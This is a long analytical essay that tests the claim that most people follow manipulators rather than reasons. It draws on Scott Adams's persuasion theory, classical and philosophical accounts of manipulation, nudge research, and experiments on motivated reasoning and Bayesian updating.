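# Are most people led by manipulation and not by reasons? The claim and the evidence

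## The view that people follow manipulators and not reasons

The manipulation view is the claim that biases, rather than reasons, move most people, and that anyone who exploits those biases can lead them. A reason here is any consideration that bears on whether a claim is true or an act is worth doing, such as a trial showing that a medicine works. A cue is a feature of a message or its source that can sway people without giving them an argument, such as the white coat on an actor in a medicine advertisement. Persuasion can use either, since it means changing what someone believes, prefers or does through communication, whether by good means or bad. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or misuses a person's judgement, though philosophers dispute the exact definition.

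If most people follow manipulators and not reasons, then newspapers that check facts, candidates who publish costed plans and citizens who argue with their neighbours are mostly wasting their effort, and power goes to whoever has the best slogans. People have held this view since antiquity, and its best-known recent advocate was a cartoonist. Psychologists and political scientists have tested parts of it since the 1940s.

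### Scott Adams and the master persuader

Scott Adams (1957–2026) drew *Dilbert*, a newspaper comic strip about engineers with an incompetent boss. He trained as a hypnotist in his twenties, and he told Michael Cavna of the *Washington Post* (2016) that the training taught him "humans are deeply irrational". He expressed this attitude in his books long before he wrote about politics. *Scott A. on Scott A. on Scott A.* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quotes a line from *The Dilbert Principle*, Adams's 1990s satire on management: "It's useless to expect rational behavior from the people you work with".

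In a 2015 radio interview on *The Scott Horton Show*, Adams described a mechanism he called the moist robot hypothesis. He said that people are in effect programmed computers, that free will is an illusion, and that someone with the right skills can program people through their "user interface". He illustrated this with two Republican candidates for president. When Senator Rand Paul offers a good idea about taxes, listeners can consider it, and they usually reject it because people do not like to change their minds. Donald Trump "doesn't work on that level", Adams said, but uses automatic associations that listeners never stop to inspect. For instance, Trump would ask whether Hillary Clinton was the worst secretary of state of all time, and anyone who tried to think of a worse one had already accepted that she was bad. Car dealers do the same when they ask a customer whether the blue car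 or the red one would look better in the driveway. Adams held that the trick works even on people who know about it.

He called someone with this skill at the highest level a "Master Persuader". His book about Trump's election, *Win Bigly: Persuasion in a World Where Facts Don't Matter* (2017), sorts persuaders into three grades. He puts himself in the lowest, "commercial grade", and cognitive scientists above him, and he tells readers to trust the scientist wherever the two disagree. At the top he puts a few people, such as Trump and Steve Jobs, who combine the tools of persuasion with an appetite for risk and an outsized personality. According to the publisher's description on NetGalley, the book advises persuaders who want people to think an issue is important to say something roughly right with a big exaggeration in it, and let everyone spend hours disputing the exaggeration.

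On *The Jordan Harbinger Show*, a podcast, Adams said that people are irrational about 90 per cent of the time and reason well only about small things they do not care about. He also said that about 98 per cent of people will not change their politics whatever facts they hear. Neither figure is strong evidence, since the first is a hypnotist's rule of thumb and Adams could not name the recent study he cited for the second. He offered the whole view as a "filter" that predicts events well, and he allowed that it might not be true.

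Adams died in January 2026. That month the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who had read him since childhood, published a memorial essay, *The Dilbert Afterlife* (2026). *The Dilbert Afterlife* summarizes Adams's doctrine as the view that most people are "irrational sheep" who cannot be directed by rational persuasion, only by "charismatic manipulators" who play on their biases. Alexander admitted to phrasing this in a "maximally hostile way" but maintained that it was "not wrong". Alexander's best evidence comes from *The Religion War*, a novel in which Adams has a rhyming joke about God end a religious war. A character explains that "human brains have a limited capacity for logic and evidence", and that repetition has always decided what people take to be true. Adams had also written much the same in his own voice. In a blog post that Cavna quoted, he wrote of facts not mattering,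 "They never have and they never will."

Adams's admirers objected to the comparison of people to sheep. In *Highlights From The Comments On Scott Adams*, Alexander printed a reply from a reader who thought it was wrong to assume that only lesser people can be manipulated. The reader wrote that Adams believed everyone was like this, "even himself", and used self-affirmations to manipulate himself. Adams's own stories support the reader's account. He told Harbinger that as a young bank teller he had described an armed robber to the FBI as a balding man in a long trench coat, but the security tape showed a much younger man with a full head of hair and a big moustache. Alexander took back the phrase "lesser humans" from his essay as needlessly inflammatory, but he did not accept that manipulating oneself excuses manipulating others.

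The reply partly clears Adams of the charge of contempt, but it creates a difficulty for his theory. A critic in *The Comics Journal* agreed that culture, upbringing and biology program people, but thought the obvious lesson was to be modest about one's own opinions, which may come from programming one has not yet questioned. That applies to the moist robot hypothesis too. A biased person can still be right, so this does not refute Adams, but it does mean that neither his confidence nor his long experience as a hypnotist can replace evidence.

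### Older versions

Plato presented this dispute in the *Gorgias*, a dialogue from the early fourth century BC named after a famous teacher of rhetoric. Gorgias boasts that he has persuaded patients to accept treatment when his brother, a doctor, could not. He says that if an orator and a doctor competed before an assembly for the post of city physician, the orator would win. Socrates does not deny this, but he points out that the orator wins only among people who know nothing about medicine, and that he gives them belief without knowledge. Socrates calls rhetoric a knack for pleasing people and says it stands to justice as pastry-cooking stands to medicine. A doctor prosecuted by a pastry cook before a jury of children, he says, would have no defence. But an orator who depends on pleasing an audience also has to follow it, and Socrates teases Callicles, an ambitious Athenian, for changing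 his opinions whenever the people disagree with him.

Gustave Le Bon, a French writer on science and society, gave this view a psychological basis in *The Crowd* (1895). He argued that a person who joins a crowd loses critical judgement, becomes as suggestible as a hypnotised subject and quickly catches the emotions of the people nearby. In his view, crowds think in images, and a leader who wants to move them should affirm something, repeat it and let it spread instead of reasoning with them. Le Bon counted juries, electorates and parliaments as crowds, so his theory covered most of politics. He supported it with historical anecdotes. He also thought that beneath people's changeable opinions lie a few fixed beliefs, which form slowly and which no orator can quickly uproot.

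Edward Bernays, a pioneer of American public relations, opens *Propaganda* (1928) with the claim that the people who deliberately shape the habits and opinions of the masses form "an invisible government". He thought a large democracy could not run smoothly without one. He worked through people the public already trusted. To sell bacon, an old-fashioned salesman would print advertisements telling people to eat more of it. The new kind of salesman asks who influences what people eat, and gets physicians to say in public that bacon is wholesome. The customer who then buys bacon has followed a cue, though not a foolish one, since doctors usually know more about diet than their patients. Bernays had a service to sell, which is a reason to discount his success stories and to give more weight to his warning to businesses that they cannot mould the public at will.

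In Plato's account an orator needs an ignorant audience, and in Le Bon's a leader needs a crowd. Adams dropped both conditions and applied his claim about master persuaders to people in general.

### The view as an argument

The view can be set out as four premises and a conclusion.

1. People reason mainly to defend what they already believe.
2. So facts and arguments rarely change their minds.
3. Emotions, cues and mental shortcuts do change them.
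4. Skilled persuaders can use these at will to lead large numbers of people.

Conclusion: arguing rationally with most people is futile.

Psychologists call the behaviour in premise 1 motivated reasoning, which means handling evidence to reach the conclusion one wants instead of the one the evidence best supports. Adams made the same point when he told Harbinger that people vote with their side and work out why afterwards.

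The conclusion needs only the first two premises. If arguments move almost nobody, then arguing is futile even without manipulators. Premises 3 and 4 add the claim that somebody else is in charge. The argument also depends on words of quantity. "Rarely" might mean one listener in a thousand or one in ten, and an argument that wins over one listener in ten is far from futile. "At will" in premise 4 is the strongest phrase, because it means that the persuader picks the direction. A politician who finds out where people already want to go, and gets there first, has not led them at will. Adams did not always hold the premise at full strength. On the podcast *Manifold*, in early 2020, he said that the other side in American politics is "beyond persuasion", and he presented Trump's feat as winning the support of some 95 per cent of Republicans.

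One can also accept much of premise 3 and still reject the conclusion. A friendly reviewer of *Win Bigly* in the *Claremont Review of Books* accepted Adams's account of Trump's technique and saw nothing in it foreign to the American constitution. The reviewer noted that Alexander Hamilton began the first *Federalist* essay by saying that ambition, greed and party feeling would influence both sides of the debate over ratification. Even so, Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay wrote eighty-five closely argued essays. *Scott Adams, Donald Trump and the Ethics of Persuasion*, a hostile 2017 essay in *Quillette*, objected instead to Adams's step from the claim that people are irrational to the claim that nobody can do anything about it, so one may as well exploit it. Evidence for the first claim is not evidence for the second.

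A more basic problem is that the view needs the same people to resist reasons (premise 2) and give way to manipulators (premises 3 and 4). These requirements don't contradict each other, since cues could, as Adams argues in the Rand Paul example, get past the faculty that resists arguments. But evidence that people resist reasons doesn't show that manipulators can move them. If 98 voters in 100 keep their opinions after reading facts that count against them, they may be people whom nothing moves, including manipulation.

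| | Cues move people | Cues do not move people |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasons move people** | Open to both | Rational in the strict sense |
| **Reasons do not move people** | The manipulation view | Stubborn towards everyone |

Evidence that people ignore facts rules out the top row, but it doesn't show which of the two cells in the bottom row is right. The view that people follow manipulators also needs evidence that a slogan or a frightening picture moves the same kind of people, on the same question, much further than an argument does. Real people will fall somewhere between the cells, so studies need to measure how far each kind of message moves them.

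### How to measure persuasion

Anecdotes are poor evidence on this question. Adams told the *Manifold* hosts that Trump's nickname "Low-energy Jeb" had by itself ended the chances of Jeb Bush, an early favourite for the Republican nomination in 2016. It may have, but Bush may have been losing anyway, and nobody can rerun the campaign without the nickname to find out.

In a randomised persuasion experiment, researchers randomly choose which participants see a message. The rest, the control group, see nothing or something irrelevant. Then everyone answers the same questions. Because the choice is random, the two groups are alike on average in age, party, temperament and everything else, including things the researchers never thought to measure. Both groups are also exposed to the same news. So if their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the message caused the difference. The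 message's effect size is the difference between the groups' average answers.

Suppose 1,000 people read a leaflet in favour of a new tram line and a control group of 1,000 do not. If 540 of the readers and 500 of the control group support the tram, the leaflet's effect is 4 percentage points. This is a net effect, so the leaflet could have won over 40 people and put off none, or won over 100 and put off 60.

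In many studies, people give a rating instead of a yes or no, and researchers usually report the effect in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around the average. If the control group gives the tram an average rating of 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 25, then typically about two-thirds of its members answered between 25 and 75. If the leaflet's readers give an average of 52, the effect is 2 divided by 25, or 0.08 standard deviations. This moves the average reader from the 50th to about the 53rd percentile of the control group. When opinion is evenly split, a yes-or-no answer has a standard deviation of 50 percentage points, so the 4-point effect above is also 0.08 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.1 standard deviations is about 5 points.

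Chance alone makes any two groups differ a little, so detecting a small effect takes large samples. With 1,000 people in each group, the leaflet's true effect could plausibly be anything from just below zero to a little over 8 points. With 10,000 in each group, the range narrows to about 2.6 to 5.4 points.

The cleanest test of the manipulation view would have three groups. One would see nothing, one would read a good argument for the tram, and one would see a slogan or an emotional film with no argument. If support for the tram were 50, 51 and 65 per cent, respectively, the view would look strong. Results of 50, 54 and 55 would count against it, and 50, 50 and 50 would mean that people had kept their views whatever they were shown.

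When Horton called one of Trump's techniques a cheap trick, Adams replied that a technique seen in isolation would of course not mean much, and that Trump's listeners get "a blizzard of associations" every time he speaks. This is a fair objection to experiments in which people see one message once. Researchers can partly meet it by randomising repeated messages, or by sending a whole campaign to some districts and not to others. But the objection applies equally to studies of arguments. People hear the case against smoking many times, and an argument that moves people by a point or two on a single reading may move them much more over ten years.

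## What separates a reason, a cue and a manipulation

The three-group tram experiment works only if researchers can tell a good argument from a slogan or an emotional film. People who hold the manipulation view usually take this distinction for granted. They separate rational argument from every other influence, and whenever one of those other influences moves people, they count it as proof that people do not follow reasons.

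An example from the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics at Oxford illustrates the difference. Suppose a friend is saving too little for retirement. You could work through the compound interest with her, or you could change the default on her pension form and rely on the common habit of leaving forms unchanged. On the usual view, working through the interest appeals to her reason, while changing the default bypasses it. But if the people who set the default know more about pensions than she does, their choice is also some evidence of how much she should save.

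Judging cases like this requires a definition of evidence that does not mention argument. In probability theory, an observation is evidence for a claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. The ratio of these two likelihoods measures the strength of the evidence. If the ratio is 1, the observation should not change anyone's mind.

### Six hard cases

In a hospital, most people in white coats have medical training and most visitors wear something else, so a white coat is good evidence of medical knowledge. A patient who believes a diagnosis because the person giving it wears a white coat has followed a cue and also reasoned correctly. An actor's white coat in a medicine advertisement is not evidence that the medicine works, because the manufacturer would use it either way. A viewer who trusts the medicine more because of the coat has made a mistake, though the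 same habit works well in hospitals.

A party's endorsement of a bill can be stronger evidence than it looks. Suppose a voter has no time to read a bill on water rights, but her party has endorsed 80 per cent of the past bills she would have supported after studying them and 30 per cent of those she would have opposed. If she starts out undecided, the endorsement should raise her confidence that she would support this bill from 50 per cent to 80/(80 + 30), or about 73 per cent. For an undecided voter with those two percentages reversed, the same endorsement should lower it to about 27 per cent. Both voters have updated correctly, though in a survey they would look like blind partisans because the same label moved them in opposite directions.

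The evidence a default option gives depends on who set it and why. If pension trustees must act in the members' interest, the default rate they choose is some evidence of how much it is sensible to save. A shop's pre-ticked newsletter box is evidence only of what is good for the shop.

A photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet informs a smoker who did not know what smoking does. A smoker who already knows the risks learns nothing from it, but may not have given them any weight, and the picture can raise their fear to match the danger. An insurance company that puts a plane wreck on a poster raises fear well beyond the danger, even if the photograph is genuine, because a photograph shows that something can happen but not how often.

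A job candidate who shaves for the interview gives the employer little evidence of how he usually looks, but some evidence that he wants the job. Suppose 98 per cent of keen candidates shave and 80 per cent of indifferent ones do. Then seeing that a candidate has shaved barely helps the employer tell the two apart. Seeing stubble helps much more, because indifferent candidates are ten times as likely as keen ones to turn up unshaven.

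Unlike a white coat, an advertisement made only of selected true facts consists entirely of reasons, but it can still mislead. Suppose a firm runs twenty trials of a useless drug, each with a one-in-twenty chance of looking favourable by luck. There is about a 64 per cent chance that at least one will. If the firm accurately describes only a favourable trial, readers who take it for a fair sample will wrongly believe that the drug works.

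So some influences without arguments give good evidence, and some that consist entirely of facts mislead.

### Three accounts of manipulation

In *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026), Robert Noggle groups most accounts of when an influence is manipulative into three families.

Many people think of manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would be the clearest case if it worked as well as popular accounts claim. But if manipulation had to bypass deliberation completely, a guilt trip would not count, since the victim does think about whether to give in. In 2019, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed that manipulation is hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. That definition excludes a teenager who openly nags a parent for a new phone, though nagging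 is a standard example of manipulation. A wider definition that covered every non-rational influence would include the lung photograph and the shaven candidate, which few people would call manipulative.

Other philosophers treat manipulation as trickery. Noggle proposed in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. On his account, beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to whatever matters most for the choice. Shakespeare's Iago, who makes Othello jealous of a faithful wife, fits this account, and so does the insurance company with its plane wreck. The nagging teenager is a counterexample here too, because the parent who gives in may believe nothing false and feel nothing inappropriate.

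Treating manipulation as pressure that stops short of coercion explains the teenager's case better. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, writing on medical consent in 1986, described a patient who takes a drug because the doctor will be upset otherwise. The patient is not convinced but finds it awkward to refuse. The pressure account does not fit Iago, who puts no pressure on Othello, and most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that it is one way to manipulate.

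Noggle (2025) tries to cover both trickery and pressure by defining manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. In his view, people who give in to pressure also make a mistake, because they act against their own better judgement. Michael Klenk focuses on the speaker's attitude, and holds that manipulators use whatever works without caring whether it shows the hearer any reasons. Shlomo Cohen (2025) doubts that any set of necessary conditions can define manipulation. He thinks an influence is manipulative to the extent that it fits the metaphor of operating a person like a machine. Adams's moist robot hypothesis takes that metaphor literally and applies it to all influence, so he cannot say what distinguishes manipulation from other influence.

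These philosophers also disagree about whose standards determine what counts as manipulation. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, discusses Noggle's definition as the leading one based on the influencer's intention. A campaigner who frightens people with a false statistic that she believes is not manipulating anybody under an intention-based definition, but she may be if the definition depends only on whether the hearer ends up with a faulty belief.

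The manipulation view is a claim about hearers, so a definition of manipulation based on what the speaker tries to do cannot settle whether it is true. Even if a politician tried to operate voters like machines, they may have ignored him or agreed with him for reasons of their own.

### Levy's defence of trusting cues

The philosopher Neil Levy has made the most thorough case that people who follow cues are usually being rational. In *Bad Beliefs*, he argues that ordinary people are much more rational than most researchers think, and that bad beliefs come mostly from polluted sources of information. A bad belief, in his sense, is one that contradicts settled expert opinion, such as the belief that vaccines cause autism. Levy restates the argument in *What should educators do about bad beliefs?* (2026).

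The argument starts from how little anyone can check. Levy cites a physics paper from the 1980s with ninety-nine authors, on which one subgroup had spent sixty person-years, so each author had to take most of the paper on trust. This is hard to dispute, but it shows only that people must trust somebody, not that they choose well whom to trust.

Levy's second premise is meant to fill that gap. Children and adults both prefer informants who have proved competent and wish them well, and both standards are sensible. In politics, Levy says, people apply the same standards when they defer to their party's leaders, who share their values and whose position is evidence of competence. This step is weaker, because high office is better evidence of skill at winning elections than of knowledge about water rights, and leaders have donors and coalition partners to please. If a party had endorsed 60 per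 cent of the bills a voter would support and 50 per cent of those she would oppose, its endorsement should raise her confidence that she would support a bill only from 50 to about 55 per cent, and few voters know their party's figures.

The last premise is that unreliable sources can look trustworthy to intelligent people, and reliable ones can look untrustworthy. Levy points out that distrust of official health advice is highest in groups with the worst health, some of whom doctors have neglected or experimented on. So people with false beliefs may have reasoned as well as people with true ones. A reviewer of *Bad Beliefs* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* could not see how a belief can be both bad in Levy's sense and rational, since by Levy's definition the evidence is overwhelmingly against a bad belief and the believer is in an excellent position to know this. Levy can answer that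 someone may know what the experts think and still have grounds to distrust them, because the expert consensus is weak evidence to a person whom the experts have treated badly. That answer is much less convincing for people whose only ground for distrust is that their party told them scientists are corrupt.

Levy also thinks that fewer people hold bizarre beliefs than surveys suggest. He and his colleagues asked 1,044 Australians about six conspiracy theories from earlier studies and one the team invented, that the Canadian army is breeding giant, super-intelligent raccoons to invade nearby countries. People who endorsed the raccoon theory endorsed 4.08 of the other six on average, compared with 0.50 for people who rejected it. Of those who endorsed it, 56 per cent also agreed both that the coronavirus was a myth and that 5G masts were spreading it. Some of them may be extraordinarily gullible,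 but most were probably joking or not paying attention. Anyone who cites such surveys as evidence that the public will believe anything should first exclude these respondents.

Levy applies the same reasoning to nudges. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* quotes the standard definition of a nudge as something that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding options or changing incentives much. Defaults, reminders and fruit at eye level in a cafeteria are examples. In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019), Levy argues that people take most nudges as implicit recommendations. A surgeon who says that 90 per cent of patients survive an operation, rather than that 10 per cent die, hints that she favours it. Recommendations from people who probably know better are evidence, so a well-designed nudge gives people reasons and does not bypass their reasoning.

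The weak point is the claim about how nudges work. *Beyond Standard Defaults* lists other explanations for default effects: people prefer things as they are, they mind losing what they have more than they enjoy gaining something new, and accepting a default saves effort. A study of lung specialists deciding about a CT scan illustrates Levy's reply. When nobody had ordered a scan, 54 per cent ordered one. When they learned that one was already on order, 71 per cent let it stand. The researchers called this a bias, while Levy calls it respect for a colleague's judgement. The results fit both explanations, and they also fit a reluctance to overrule someone.

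People also follow defaults more when they are tired or distracted, which looks like laziness. Levy answers that tired people have worse judgment and so should rely more on advice. But the recommendation theory and the laziness theory then both predict this finding, so it can't be used to choose between them.

Openness might separate them a little better. Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) quote in *Warning* the philosopher Luc Bovens's worry that a healthy cafeteria layout may work less well once the students know its purpose. *Transparent by choice* reports the opposite for online defaults, where people complied more when the designers disclosed the default in advance. That counts against the idea that defaults work only when people are unaware of them. It fits Levy's theory quite well, since an adviser who declares her purpose seems more trustworthy, though a lazy person could also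 comply with an announced default.

Even if Levy is right about the psychology, the person who sets the default can still exploit that psychology. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, accepts that people can reason well while a designer nudges them, but argues that the designer can then use their good reasoning to steer them towards the designer's own ends. Levy similarly concedes that a bad default misleads people as a lie does. On this view, manipulators sometimes succeed, but they do so by giving bad inputs to people who are trying to get things right.

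### Alexander's tests and the estate tax

Alexander came to the question through the shaven job candidate, who influences the interviewer "through some channel other than facts". He admits that he can't draw a perfect line and offers three tests:

1. Is the person trying to convey true information more effectively?
2. Would failing to do it also convey information? (An unshaven candidate would falsely suggest that he did not want the job.)
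3. Has the target in effect consented to this much influence?

Shaving passes all three tests. Alexander thought some of what Adams did would fail at least one, and his example was Adams's account in *Win Bigly* of how he went from observing the 2016 election to trying to change its result.

The cause was Hillary Clinton's proposal in September 2016 to raise the tax on large inheritances from 40 to 45 per cent and, according to Fortune (2016), to as much as 65 per cent on property above $500 million. Marketplace (2016) reported that the threshold would fall from $5.45 million to $3.5 million, and that about two estates in a thousand owed the tax at the time. Adams took the plan personally, dismissed fairness as "an argument for idiots and children" and declared "Persuasion war".

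Scott Adams openly gave the estate tax as his main reason for endorsing Donald Trump, in a blog post that Quartz quotes in *“Dilbert” creator Scott Adams has endorsed Donald Trump*. He wrote that various governments already took about half of each dollar he earned and that Clinton would take half of the rest when he died, for a total of 75 per cent. This is an argument that a reader can check. At the existing 40 per cent estate tax rate, the total would be 70 per cent, so on his own figures Clinton's plan would have cost him 5 more cents on each dollar.

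Other claims he made to his readers do worse on the first test. In the same post he wrote that people who understood Trump's technique might see him as the safest candidate ever to get so close to the presidency. The following year he conceded to the podcaster Sam Harris that Trump was a greater risk than "some vanilla president". The Quillette essay suggests that he chose the claim to suit the listener. If so, neither version conveyed much about how safe Trump was.

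The second test gives a mixed result. Adams had endorsed Clinton in June, so silence in September would have left a false impression. That gave him good reason to announce the change, but he had no such reason to use persuasion techniques. As for consent, people who read an endorsement expect advocacy, and regular readers of Adams's blog knew that he studied persuasion, but people who came across his phrases second-hand had not consented.

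Alexander concedes that a defender of Adams could point to other things Adams said. A few sentences after dismissing fairness, Adams says he earned his money by hard work and had already paid tax on it, and later he says he wanted to stand up to bullies among Clinton's supporters. Alexander answers that Adams habitually gave one selfish explanation and one public-spirited one so that he could retreat to whichever was convenient.

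The case against the tax could be made by argument alone. Two weeks before the blog post, Mankiw (2016), an economist who had advised George W. Bush, argued against it on grounds of fairness in a newspaper column, *Why Taxing Fairly Means Not Taxing Inheritances*.

I think Adams fails the first test and partly fails the other two. But Alexander granted Adams's persuasive powers only for the sake of argument, and nobody measured whether the blog changed any votes, so the episode shows only an attempt at manipulation.

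### Which cues support the manipulation view

A cue supports the view when it moves people further than the information in it warrants. Researchers can test this by keeping the cue the same and changing how strong it is as evidence. For example, they could tell half the participants that pension experts chose a default and the other half that it was chosen by a coin toss. If both groups follow the default equally often, Levy is wrong about that default.

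| Cue | Movement that good reasoning explains | Movement that would support the manipulation view |
|---|---|---|
| White coat | Patients trust a doctor in a hospital | Viewers trust a medicine more although they know an actor is wearing the coat |
| Party endorsement | Voters who have not read a bill follow their party | Voters who understand the bill follow their party against their own aims |
| Default | People accept a rate that advisers chose | People accept a rate that they know a coin toss chose |
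| Frightening photograph | Smokers who made light of a known risk take it seriously | People fear a rare danger more than a common one after seeing the figures for both |
| Shaven candidate | Interviewers infer that he wants the job | Interviewers prefer him to an unshaven candidate with a much better record |
| Selected true facts | Readers who think the sample is fair believe it | Readers who know about the missing trials believe it anyway |

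Ballot order in real elections can come close to the coin toss. Where officials draw the order of names by lot, being listed first is no evidence of a candidate's quality, yet it wins votes. Levy cites an estimate that voters who simply number the candidates from top to bottom make up about 0.7 per cent of the total in Australia, where voting is compulsory. He grants that a preference for the top name is a misfire. Here a cue does move people without giving them evidence, but the effect is small and strongest among voters who know least about the candidates, and no persuader can choose who benefits when the order is drawn by lot.

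The selected facts are a problem for Adams's claim for a different reason. They are clearly manipulation on the trickery account, and they can work on a great many people, but they work because readers respond to facts. The firm with the useless drug doesn't mention its failed trials because it expects that readers who saw them would stop buying the drug.

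## Do people reason only to defend what they already believe?

The drug firm expects its readers to follow the evidence they see. According to premise 1 of the manipulation view, most people instead settle on a belief first and then use their reasoning to defend it. Psychologists have tested versions of this claim for about fifty years. They have easily shown that people judge evidence for their own side more favorably than evidence against it. It is much harder to show that people do this because of what they want to believe, since someone with no preference about the answer would often do the same.

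### Wanting a particular answer

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda set out the account that later researchers mostly start from. She counted any wish about the outcome of reasoning as a motive and distinguished two kinds. People with accuracy goals want the right answer, whatever it is, while people with directional goals want a particular answer. Both groups think about the question, but their goals affect which memories they recall and which rules they apply. Later writers mostly use "motivated reasoning" for the directional kind only.

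Suppose a student wants to believe that she will do well at university. She remembers her good marks more readily than her bad ones, and she works out a theory of why her personality suits academic work. She feels objective because she does not notice that she searched only part of her memory, or that she could have argued the opposite if she had wanted to believe it.

Kunda argued that this kind of reasoning has a limit. People try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits". If the student has failed every exam, she will have trouble building that case. So even if everybody reasoned this way, premise 2 would not follow, because strong enough evidence would leave people with no plausible case for the conclusion they want.

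Wanting to be accurate can weaken biases too. In a simulated murder trial that Kunda describes, people who expected to justify their verdict to others were less swayed by whichever evidence came first. This happened only if they knew before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify their verdict, which suggests that they read more carefully rather than just answering more cautiously. But in another experiment, people who expected to justify their judgments gave more weight to irrelevant details about the person they were judging.

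### The classic experiments

*Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) provides the most famous evidence for premise 1. The researchers surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with firm views on the death penalty, half for it and half against. Each student read about two made-up studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it does not. For each study, the students first saw a card with the result, then a description of the method with criticisms and replies. They gave ratings on a scale from −8 to 8.

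| | Supporters of the death penalty | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| How convincing was the study that found deterrence? | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| How convincing was the study that found none? | −1.8 | 0.1 |
| How has your view of the death penalty changed? | 1.5 (more in favour) | −1.7 (more against) |

Each side found the study that supported its view more convincing, and after reading the same mixed evidence, each side said it had become surer of its original view. A general preference for one research method cannot explain this, because Lord and colleagues gave some students a study finding deterrence that used one method and gave the rest one that used the other.

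After seeing only a result card reporting that a study had found deterrence, supporters moved 1.3 points in favour of the death penalty, and opponents also moved 0.4 points in favour. After a card reporting no deterrence, supporters moved 0.7 points against it and opponents 0.9. The two sides reacted in opposite directions only after they had read the details and the criticisms. This fits Kunda's account, in which people need material before they can build a case.

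The last row of the table is the weakest evidence, because the students estimated for themselves how much their views had changed, and people who have just spent an hour finding fault with the other side may overestimate it. Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the experiment online with 118 people and got very similar ratings of the two studies and even larger self-reported shifts. But they point out that researchers who measured opinions before and after never found that the two sides had moved apart. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that some people become more extreme after reading mixed evidence, but not many. The 1979 experiment also had no control group, since all 48 students read both studies. When Guess and Coppock randomly varied how much evidence of each kind people saw, supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence they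 saw.

Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, shared the complaint about self-reported change. They also thought earlier experiments had used arguments too bland to provoke anyone, so they tried to do better by taking theirs from real campaign groups, such as the National Rifle Association. In two experiments, 126 and 136 students at Stony Brook University rated four arguments for and four against gun control or affirmative action. The students were told to set their feelings aside and that they would have to explain the controversy to other students. Those with strong views and good political knowledge still rated the arguments on their own side as stronger. They also spent their effort on finding flaws in the opposing arguments and accepted the ones they agreed with unchallenged.

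In another part of the experiment, the students could open eight of sixteen hidden arguments, each labelled with the group it came from. They tended to open arguments from groups they agreed with. Taber and Lodge asked the same six opinion questions before and after each task, and found that views became more extreme, especially among the students who knew most about politics.

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, gave the idea its most striking form. They asked 1,111 American adults to read a small table of results from an invented experiment on a skin cream. The problem works like this one, which uses made-up figures:

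| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 200 | 100 |
| Did not use it | 80 | 20 |

Two-thirds of the people who used the cream got better, but four-fifths of those who did not use it got better, so the cream did harm. A hurried reader sees that 200 users got better and only 100 did not, or that only 80 people got better without the cream, and concludes that the cream works. Kahan and colleagues chose their figures so that both comparisons gave the wrong answer. Other participants saw the same figures labelled as the results of a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The researchers also switched the column headings, so that some participants saw figures in which the ban reduced crime and others saw figures in which it increased crime.

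People who did well on a test of numeracy, the ability to reason with numbers, did much better than others on the skin cream problem. On the handgun ban problem, answers split along party lines, most widely among the most numerate. Kahan and colleagues explained this by the social consequences of holding a belief. A voter who is wrong about climate change does almost nothing to the climate, but a voter who disagrees about it with everyone at church or at work may lose those people's trust. Each person therefore benefits from believing what the group believes, and clever people are better at finding grounds for it. The collective result is bad policy, which the researchers compared to the overgrazing of common land.

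However, they also wrote that very few facts become signs of group membership. Americans do not split by party over whether antibiotics treat bacterial infections, and on most such questions people at every level of scientific understanding reach roughly the conclusion the evidence supports. So on this theory, premise 1 is true of a few disputes but not of most of what people believe.

### Why a rational reader can look biased

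None of the classic experiments shows what people would have done if they had wanted only the truth. Working that out requires a standard of correct reasoning, and the usual one is Bayesian updating. Under this rule, people change the probability they give a claim by exactly the amount the new evidence warrants, given what they already believed. The rule is easiest to use with odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

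Suppose a newspaper reports that a new bypass will cut traffic in the town centre. Before reading the report, three readers each gave this a 50 per cent chance, which is odds of 1 to 1. Anna thinks the newspaper is right about such things 90 per cent of the time, Ben 50 per cent and Carla 30 per cent.

Anna thinks the report has a 90 per cent chance of appearing if the claim is true and a 10 per cent chance if it is false, so her odds on the claim rise from even to 9 to 1, or 90 per cent. Ben thinks the report is equally likely either way, so he stays at 50 per cent. Carla puts the chances at 30 and 70 per cent, so her odds fall to 3 to 7, or 30 per cent. If the newspaper then publishes a second, independent report with the same finding, Anna rises to about 99 per cent and Carla falls to about 16.

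Like the two voters who saw the same party endorsement, Anna and Carla changed their views in opposite directions, and both applied the rule correctly. They differ only in how much they trust the newspaper, and Carla may have good reasons for her distrust, for instance if the paper's owner builds roads.

People's trust in a source also depends, as it should, on what it reports. Lord and colleagues gave the example of a cancer specialist who dismisses news of a herbal cure. The specialist may dearly wish the cure worked, but knows too much about cancer to believe the report.

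Suppose an opponent of the death penalty is 90 per cent sure that it does not deter murder. She thinks that half of all studies are sound and get the right answer 90 per cent of the time, and that the other half are worthless and get it right only half the time, by chance. Then she reads a study that found deterrence. On her assumptions, a sound study had only an 18 per cent chance of finding deterrence (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9), while a worthless one had a 50 per cent chance. So the probability that this study is sound falls from 50 per cent to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.50), or about 26 per cent. If it had found no deterrence, the probability would have risen to about 62 per cent.

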